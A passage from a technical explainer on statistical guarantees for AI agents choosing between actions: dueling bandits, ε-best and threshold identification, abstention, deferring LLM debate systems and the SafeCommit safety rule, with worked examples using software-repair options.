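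$$\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}\ \sum_{m\ne a^*}\frac{1}{\max_n \mathrm{KL}(p_{m,n},\,1/2)},$$

where a* is the winner, $p_{m,n}$ is the probability that m beats n, and the maximum covers the actions n that usually beat m.

The maximum appears because one clear defeat is enough to rule an action out, even if the action that beat it is not the overall winner. Suppose pinning beats reverting 60% of the time and cache clearing 65%, while reverting beats cache clearing 80% of the time. At δ = 0.05, ruling out reverting takes at least 80 duels against pinning. Ruling out cache clearing takes about 8 duels against reverting, compared with 35 against pinning.

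Gharat and colleagues also let the cost of a duel depend on the two actions, since one model may be more expensive to run. Their algorithm adapts Track-and-Stop to these costs. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' responses, it consistently cost less than a version that ignored the costs. They set δ to 10⁻¹⁰, so the test is weak evidence of how the algorithm performs at δ = 0.05.

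Duels cancel any bias that affects both actions equally, but a bias toward one action remains. If a judge's preference for tidy histories makes reverting win 60% of its duels against pinning, the agent will certify reverting if it runs enough duels.

The Condorcet winner may also differ from the action with the highest value, even with a perfect judge. Suppose one action always earns 50 points, while another earns 60 points 60% of the time and nothing otherwise. The second action wins 60% of the duels but averages only 36 points. A Condorcet winner may not exist at all, since it can happen that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

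Language models have had trouble deciding when to stop comparing actions. *Beyond Numeric Rewards* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo quickly included the best of five actions in its duels, often sooner than standard algorithms did. But it kept comparing the same few leaders without settling on one, and misleading early results could keep it stuck on inferior actions. The researchers therefore let the model suggest duels while a conventional algorithm checked its suggestions and eliminated the losing actions.

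## Weaker guarantees and the choice to abstain

Suppose another build fails, and pinning succeeds 82% of the time, reverting 80% and clearing the cache 40%. At δ = 0.05, certifying that pinning is best takes at least about 8,200 executions. Nearly all of them are needed to distinguish pinning from reverting, two good repairs whose success rates differ by 0.02. The agent can avoid most of these executions by giving a weaker guarantee. The table gives the minimum number of executions for each guarantee, calculated from these success rates.

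| Promise | What the agent declares | Minimum executions |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Pinning is best | 8,200 |
| Within 0.05 of the best | No repair beats pinning by more than 0.05 | 660 |
| Above a threshold of 0.6 | Pinning succeeds more than 60% of the time | 24 |
| A set that contains the best | The best repair is pinning or reverting | 27 |
| A pick under a fixed budget | Nothing | Any number |

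The figure of 660 comes from a formula for very small δ, so at δ = 0.05 it is only a rough guide.

### Within a tolerance of the best

Here the agent must name, with probability at least 1 − δ, an action whose value is at most ε below the best. Jourdan, Degenne and Kaufmann (2023), in *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond*, describe the cost in a simple way. It equals the cost of certifying the best action in a problem where the named action is better by ε than it really is. For two actions with Gaussian results, the number of executions at small δ is about

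$$\frac{8\sigma^2}{(\Delta+\varepsilon)^2}\,\ln\frac1\delta.$$

With ε = 0.05, the agent has to detect a difference of 0.07 instead of 0.02, which takes about a twelfth as many executions.

A tolerance of ε lowers the bound exactly as much as knowing in advance that the margin is at least ε. In both cases the agent can ignore problems in which reverting leads by less than ε, either because the known margin rules them out or because pinning is still an acceptable answer under the tolerance.

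The oldest guarantee of this kind, which Bechhofer introduced in 1954, uses an *indifference zone*. Under the definition in *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015), a procedure must pick the best action with a set probability whenever the margin exceeds a stated difference. Bechhofer's procedure executes every action equally often and picks the one with the highest average. It sets the number of executions for the worst case, in which every rival is exactly the stated difference behind the best action. For three actions with σ = 1/2, a difference of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, it needs about 735 executions of each action.

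With success rates of 82%, 80% and 40%, the procedure would select pinning about 84% of the time and reverting otherwise. The indifference-zone guarantee doesn't apply, because the 0.02 margin is too small. But *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) notes that Bechhofer's procedure also satisfies the tolerance guarantee, so either answer is acceptable.

### Above a fixed threshold

Often the agent only needs a repair that works well enough. It can fix a threshold in advance and then declare either that a named action's value is above it or that no action on the list qualifies. Let $d_a$ be the distance between action a's value and the threshold. For Gaussian results with variance σ², Jourdan and Réda (2023), in *An Anytime Algorithm for Good Arm Identification*, show that at small δ the expected number of executions is at least about ln(1/δ) times

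$$2\sigma^2\min_{a\ \text{qualifies}}\frac{1}{d_a^2}\quad\text{if some action qualifies,}\qquad 2\sigma^2\sum_a\frac{1}{d_a^2}\quad\text{if none does.}$$

The margin between actions doesn't appear in either expression. With a threshold of 0.6, the agent only has to rule out problems in which both pinning and reverting succeed less than 60% of the time. Each execution of pinning gives about 0.112 units of evidence against those problems, so 24 executions can be enough. A simple test comes fairly close to that number. If the agent chooses pinning in advance and executes it 40 times, at least 30 successes certify that its success rate exceeds 60%, and pinning succeeds that often about 91% of the time.

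The number of executions needed depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.81, certifying pinning takes at least about 8,000 executions, because pinning is only 0.01 above the threshold. At 0.9 no repair qualifies, and the agent has to rule out each one separately. That takes at least 153 executions, including about 90 of pinning and 60 of reverting.

A certificate that an action clears a threshold also remains valid when new actions can be added to the list. If the model later proposes a repair that works every time, pinning is no longer the best action, but it still succeeds more than 60% of the time. Only the answer "none", meaning that no action clears the threshold, requires a complete list.

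When many actions qualify, the agent has to find just one of them. Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, determined how much easier this makes the search. Number the K actions from best to worst, and let the first m be above the threshold. For results with variance 1, the cost is of order

$$\min_{1\le j\le m}\left\{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{d_j^2}+\frac1j\sum_{a=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\max\{(\mu_j-\mu_a)^2,\,d_a^2\}}\right\},$$

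up to factors that are powers of logarithms. The first term is the cost of certifying action j, and the second is the cost of finding an action at least that good. The search cost is divided by j because there are j such actions, so a random sample of K/j actions will probably include one.

Suppose a list has 1,000 repairs and the threshold is 0.6. If one repair succeeds 80% of the time and the rest 40%, the expression is about 6,300 at δ = 0.05. If 100 repairs instead of one succeed 80% of the time, it falls to about 156. Because the expression takes the minimum over j, the agent can also settle for a common, fairly good action when the best one would take too long to find.

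Li and Cheung's algorithm shuffles the list and runs separate searches on the first action, the first two, the first four and so on, giving each search one execution in turn. It stops as soon as any search certifies an action, but only the search over the whole list may return "none". The lower bound assumes δ below 10⁻⁸, and the upper bound contains roughly the fourth power of ln K, which exceeds 2,000 for 1,000 actions. The result therefore shows how the number of executions scales but doesn't predict how many an agent would need at δ = 0.05.

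Li and Cheung also explain why the agent shouldn't treat the threshold as one more action and then look for the best one. The agent would then go on to distinguish pinning from reverting, which it doesn't need to do.

### A set that contains the best

The agent can also return several actions and guarantee that the best is among them. Returning every action requires no executions, so the agent needs them only to make the set smaller. *On the Problem of Best Arm Retention* (2025) points out that a random choice of m actions out of n contains the best with probability m/n. To drop clearing the cache from the set at δ = 0.05, the agent only has to show that clearing is worse than pinning, which takes at least 27 executions.

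Successive elimination produces such a set as it runs. With anytime-valid intervals, the probability that it ever drops the best action is at most δ, so the agent can stop at any time and keep the remaining actions. It could then choose between pinning and reverting based on which is cheaper or easier to undo.

In *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024), anytime-valid sets contained the best model throughout 1,000 time points, while an older single-look method controlled its errors very poorly. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) adds a requirement that the chosen model must meet. Its set excludes a model once the data show that the model fails this requirement or does worse than one already certified to meet it.

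*On the complexity of All ε-Best Arms Identification* (Al Marjani, Kocak and Garivier, 2022) studies a different guarantee, in which the agent must list *all* actions within ε of the best. This is harder than naming one such action because the agent has to decide about every action near the boundary. With ε = 0.05, reverting is within the tolerance by only 0.03, so certifying that it belongs on the list takes at least about 3,600 executions, compared with roughly 660 for naming one acceptable repair.

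### A pick with no certificate

With a fixed budget of 20 executions for each of the three repairs, the agent will pick pinning about 56% of the time, reverting nearly all the rest of the time, and clearing the cache almost never. Its *simple regret*, the expected shortfall in success rate compared with the best repair, is about 0.009. This is a good result for 60 executions, but the agent can't calculate it because it depends on the unknown success rates.

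Jourdan and colleagues give a sampling rule that works with or without a certificate. The agent executes either the current leader or the rival that is hardest to distinguish from it given the data so far, and the rule doesn't use δ or the budget. The agent can therefore stop when it has enough evidence for a tolerance certificate, or choose an action without a certificate when it runs out of time.

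Fixing the budget also has a drawback. Jourdan and Réda describe a theorem of Degenne about finding an action above a threshold among K actions. For any fixed-budget method, there is some problem on which the error shrinks at an exponential rate K times smaller than the fixed-confidence bound would suggest.

### Declining to answer

An agent with a limited budget can name the right action, name a wrong one, or *abstain*. If it abstains, it might ask a person, take a safe default action or arrange more trials. If it names an action only when it has a certificate, and abstains when the budget runs out first, its probability of a false declaration is at most δ on every problem and at every budget. This guarantee doesn't limit how often the agent abstains.

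An error level that covers all cases doesn't limit the share of answers that are wrong. An agent that answers in 10% of cases, and answers wrongly in 5% of all cases, meets a 5% error level even though half its answers are wrong.

*Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (Huang, Hou and Tan, 2026) studies how much a few abstentions help when the agent faces many problems whose action values are drawn from a known probability distribution, the *prior*. The agent has T executions for each problem and may abstain on at most a fraction α of problems, on average over the prior. An *undetected error* occurs when it answers and names the wrong action.

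The result depends on how common near ties are. Let κ be the prior density of a zero margin between the best two actions, so that the margin is below a small number x in about κx of all problems. If the agent must always answer, its error probability for large T is at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt T}.$$

This is because the top two actions are within about 1/√T of each other in about κ/√T of the problems, and T executions can't reliably separate actions that close. Longer experiments make such problems rarer, but only polynomially.

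If the agent may abstain on a small fraction α, the lowest achievable error probability is approximately

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha^2T}{8\kappa^2}\right).$$

The exponent comes from the smallest margin left after the agent abstains. The agent uses its abstentions on the closest problems, roughly those with margins below α/κ, so every remaining problem has a margin of at least α/κ. With variance 1 and executions split equally between two actions, the probability of picking the wrong one at margin Δ is about exp(−Δ²T/8). Substituting Δ = α/κ gives the formula.

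For example, with κ = 1 and T = 40,000, an agent that always answers is wrong on at least about 0.4% of problems. For an agent that abstains on 5% of problems, the formula gives an error rate of about four in a million. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with five actions, where letting the agent abstain on just 1% to 5% of problems made the error fall roughly exponentially with the budget.

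Their algorithm tries actions more often the closer they are to the leader. At the end, it abstains if the evidence separating the leader from its closest rival is among the weakest fraction α of cases. It finds this cutoff by simulating problems from the prior, so the result is only as reliable as the prior.

The improvement nearly disappears if the abstention limit has to hold on every problem, because the agent then can't save its abstentions for near ties. Suppose two actions have a margin at which an agent that always answers is wrong 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues' formula shows that allowing 5% abstention on every problem lowers the error rate only to about 4.4%.

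### Agents that act only when a bound is met

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, apply abstention to groups of language models. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system does the following:

1. It averages the models' probabilities for each answer, and records the highest average and its lead over the next.
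2. It finds the most similar debates among past questions with known answers, using the nearest 128, 256 or 512, and calculates how often the group's answer was correct.
3. It subtracts one allowance for differences between those debates and the current one, and another for chance. The result is a lower bound on the probability that the current answer is correct.
4. It acts if this bound is high enough. Otherwise it continues the debate, and after the fourth round it defers to a person.

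The user sets a limit on the probability of acting on a wrong answer. In the experiments, 3 percentage points of that limit covered failures of the lower bound, and 2 covered information lost by reducing the debate to two numbers. The remainder was the error rate allowed among the answers the system acted on. The guarantee holds only if the allowances in step 3 and for lost information are large enough. The researchers' tests can show that an allowance is too small, but not that it is large enough.

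| Questions | Error rate if it always answered | Error budget | Share answered | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% |

The system was much more accurate on the questions it answered than it would have been on all of them. But every error budget is larger than the error rate of always answering, so a system that never deferred would also have met them all. With these settings, the system can't act on a budget below about 13%, because the allowance for chance would be about 7.6 points even if all 512 similar debates had ended correctly.

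The system deferred most on MuSR, where it acted in only two of ten random splits, and it deferred on nearly half of GPQA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to high error rates and too little calibration data. GPQA has 546 questions, which leaves about 218 for the lookup. Even the smallest neighborhood, 128 debates, includes more than half of them, so many of the "similar" debates aren't very similar.

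On the other four sets, a plain confidence threshold tuned to answer the same number of questions was about as accurate as the lower bound. But the lower bound lets the user set the error budget beforehand, without searching for a threshold on each task.

*SafeCommit* applies a stricter rule to actions with side effects. The agent keeps a list of "worlds", which are possible explanations of its evidence that differ in which actions are safe. It may take an action only if that action is safe in every world still on the list. Suppose the agent has to delete a folder of temporary files and email a note that it has finished. In one world, its records are correct. In another, the folder now holds shared results, so deleting it is unsafe. In a third, the recipient's address is out of date, so sending the email is unsafe. The agent may do neither until it has checked the folder's ownership and the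 address.

If the list contains the true world with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of an unsafe action is at most δ. The agent uses conformal calibration on past cases to set the cutoff for removing worlds from the list. If it sometimes fails to think of the true world at all, the probability of that failure adds to δ.

In a simulation at δ = 0.05, an agent that acted on the single most plausible world acted unsafely in 41.2% of cases. With the rule but no checks, the agent acted unsafely in 2.5% of cases and declined to act in 52.8%. With up to two checks, it completed 97.4% of tasks safely and acted unsafely in 2.6%. When the true world was missing from the list in about 10% of cases, unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. The simulated worlds were explicit and the checks were always accurate, so a real agent would probably do worse.

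The guarantee covers one action at a time. A 50-step task would again need δ = 0.001 at each step, and conformal calibration at that level requires at least 999 past cases.

Neither system certifies that an action is best. The debate system's bound is a threshold guarantee on how often answers in similar debates are correct. Under *SafeCommit*, if several actions are safe, the agent chooses among them by estimated reward.

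### When more evidence is worth its price

When the margin between two actions is small, certifying the better one takes more executions and is less useful. If the actions differ by Δ, choosing the wrong one loses Δ, while certifying the better one takes on the order of 1/Δ² executions. The benefit per execution is therefore proportional to Δ³, so halving the margin reduces it to an eighth.

Suppose a successful repair is worth a thousand executions. Choosing at random between pinning and reverting loses 0.01 successes on average, while certifying the better one takes executions worth at least 8.2 successes. Ruling out clearing the cache takes executions worth as little as 0.027 successes, and it lowers the average loss of a random choice from 0.147 to 0.01.

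This argument depends on the agent knowing that the margin is small. Before it has any results, the agent can't tell a margin of 0.02 from one of 0.40. It therefore needs at least enough evidence for a tolerance certificate, which rules out a large loss.

High stakes can justify more evidence. Certifying a choice between pinning and reverting is worthwhile for a single use if success is worth more than about 820,000 executions. More often, high stakes mean that the agent has measured the margin in the wrong units. If reverting destroys customer data in one case out of 100 and pinning never does, their success rates may still differ by only 0.02, but their values differ greatly once data loss is included.

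Before taking an irreversible action, an agent also needs evidence that the action is safe. A "best action" certificate doesn't provide this, because the best of several actions may still be too dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes serious harm less than once in 1,000 executions, the agent needs 2,995 executions without serious harm. If it can't rehearse the action safely, it has to rely on checks like those in *SafeCommit* or leave the decision to a person.

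Small losses matter when they add up. If the agent uses the same choice a million times, a loss of 0.01 per use means 10,000 extra failures, so an experiment of 8,200 executions is reasonable. A separate experiment may still be unnecessary, because the agent can learn from the result of each use. A low-regret procedure might lose only a few hundred successes over the million uses.

In a long task, the losses add up within a single run. A loss of 0.01 at each of fifty steps can lower the task's success rate by as much as 50 percentage points. To keep the total loss below 0.05, the agent would need a tolerance of 0.001 at every step, which can require 2,500 times as many executions per step as a tolerance of 0.05.

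Instead of setting an error level, an agent can weigh sampling costs against the quality of its final choice. *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (2025) proposes minimizing a combination of sampling costs and the shortfall in quality, and gives an algorithm that comes near the optimum on nearly all problems. Such an agent stops early when the remaining candidates seem almost equally good, but it doesn't certify that its choice is the best.

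*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests whether language models can weigh the benefit of more evidence against the penalty for gathering it. In the simplest task, one of several boxes contains a prize, and the agent knows each box's probability of containing it. The agent can check a box or commit to one, and each check multiplies the eventual reward by a discount γ. The best rule is to commit once some box's probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

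Suppose a bug is in one of three files, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If each check leaves 90% of the reward, checking before committing earns 0.864 on average, compared with 0.6 for committing at once. If each check leaves only 50%, checking first earns 0.45 on average, so committing at once is better.

The small model Qwen3-8B followed the best rule in 94% of these problems when the prompt gave the probabilities and the model could reason before answering. It did so in 23% without the probabilities, and in 20% when it had the probabilities but could not reason first. The Calibrate-Then-Act method therefore estimates the probabilities separately and puts them in the prompt.

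The improvement was much smaller on more realistic tasks. In one task, the model could answer a factual question from memory or look up a document first. Looking up a document is worthwhile if the chance of being right afterward, multiplied by the discount, exceeds the chance of being right from memory. The method raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293. The model's stated confidence was very unreliable, and correcting it with past results reduced its average error from 0.618 to 0.029.

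In another task, the model had to read a data file whose format it could partly guess from the file's name. When trained with reinforcement learning alone, the model always tested the format before running its code, however large the penalty for testing. When training included the estimated probabilities, the model sometimes ran the code first, and did so more often when the penalty for a failed attempt was small. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 without the estimates.
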